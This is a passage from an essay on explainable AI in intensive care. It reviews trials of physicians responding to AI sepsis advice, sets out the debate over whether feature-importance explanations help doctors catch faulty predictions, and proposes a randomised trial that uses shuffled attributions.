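Newer experiments with intensive-care doctors have looked at AI advice more broadly. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 simulated trials after seeing the AI's suggestions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians imperfect advice on six difficult sepsis decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have led to the best treatment 31.8% of the time. With a less prescriptive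 type of advice, physicians chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think that weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. Doctors can therefore improve on poor advice in some settings, but neither study isolates the effect of feature-importance scores.

### False reassurance or a useful check

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can help people study a model across many patients, but not judge a single prediction. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), their reason is that users often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible for an individual case, so they fall back on unwarranted intuition.

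If the map highlights a high lactate, the doctor feels reassured, although the prediction may still be wrong. If it highlights something odd, the doctor can't tell whether the model has found a real pattern or made a mistake, or whether the attribution is unfaithful. Methods also disagree on the same hospital records, so the doctor's impression may depend on which one the software uses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. On this view, hospitals should rely on thorough testing of the model and not ask doctors to check each prediction.

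Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing, so when an explanation highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure that the model recognised a kidney. Features in a health record have clear meanings, so if an explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, a doctor has a specific reason to distrust that prediction. Doctors already weigh conflicting test results and could treat an explanation as further evidence. Doctors' reports could also reveal faults that appear only after a hospital starts using the model. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace clinical trials, but think they could help developers discard implausible models before a trial.

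This reply works best for gross faults, such as a model that relies on a patient's record number. It is weaker for hourly readings, because the name "lactate" doesn't show whether the model responded to a high value, a rise or a new test. It also assumes that the attribution is faithful and complete, but a preservation mask can omit readings that the model uses.

The existing trials don't settle the dispute. Jabbour and colleagues used images, for which Cinà and colleagues would expect explanations to work poorly. Nagendran and colleagues used named features, but did not test whether explanations helped doctors reject bad advice. A better trial would give clinicians hourly risk predictions, some of them from a model with a known fault. It would randomise the clinicians to see the prediction alone, with an attribution that had passed masking tests, or with a shuffled attribution. It would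 then measure how often they rejected wrong predictions and accepted right ones.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) includes a small version of the shuffled condition. In ten cases, the researchers randomly recombined features and contributions without telling the doctors. Experts first removed any combination that resembled a plausible but rare case, which probably made the shuffled explanations easier to spot. A larger trial should keep those combinations, since they are the most likely to mislead. If shuffled explanations helped doctors as much as faithful ones, the benefit would not come from information about the model.
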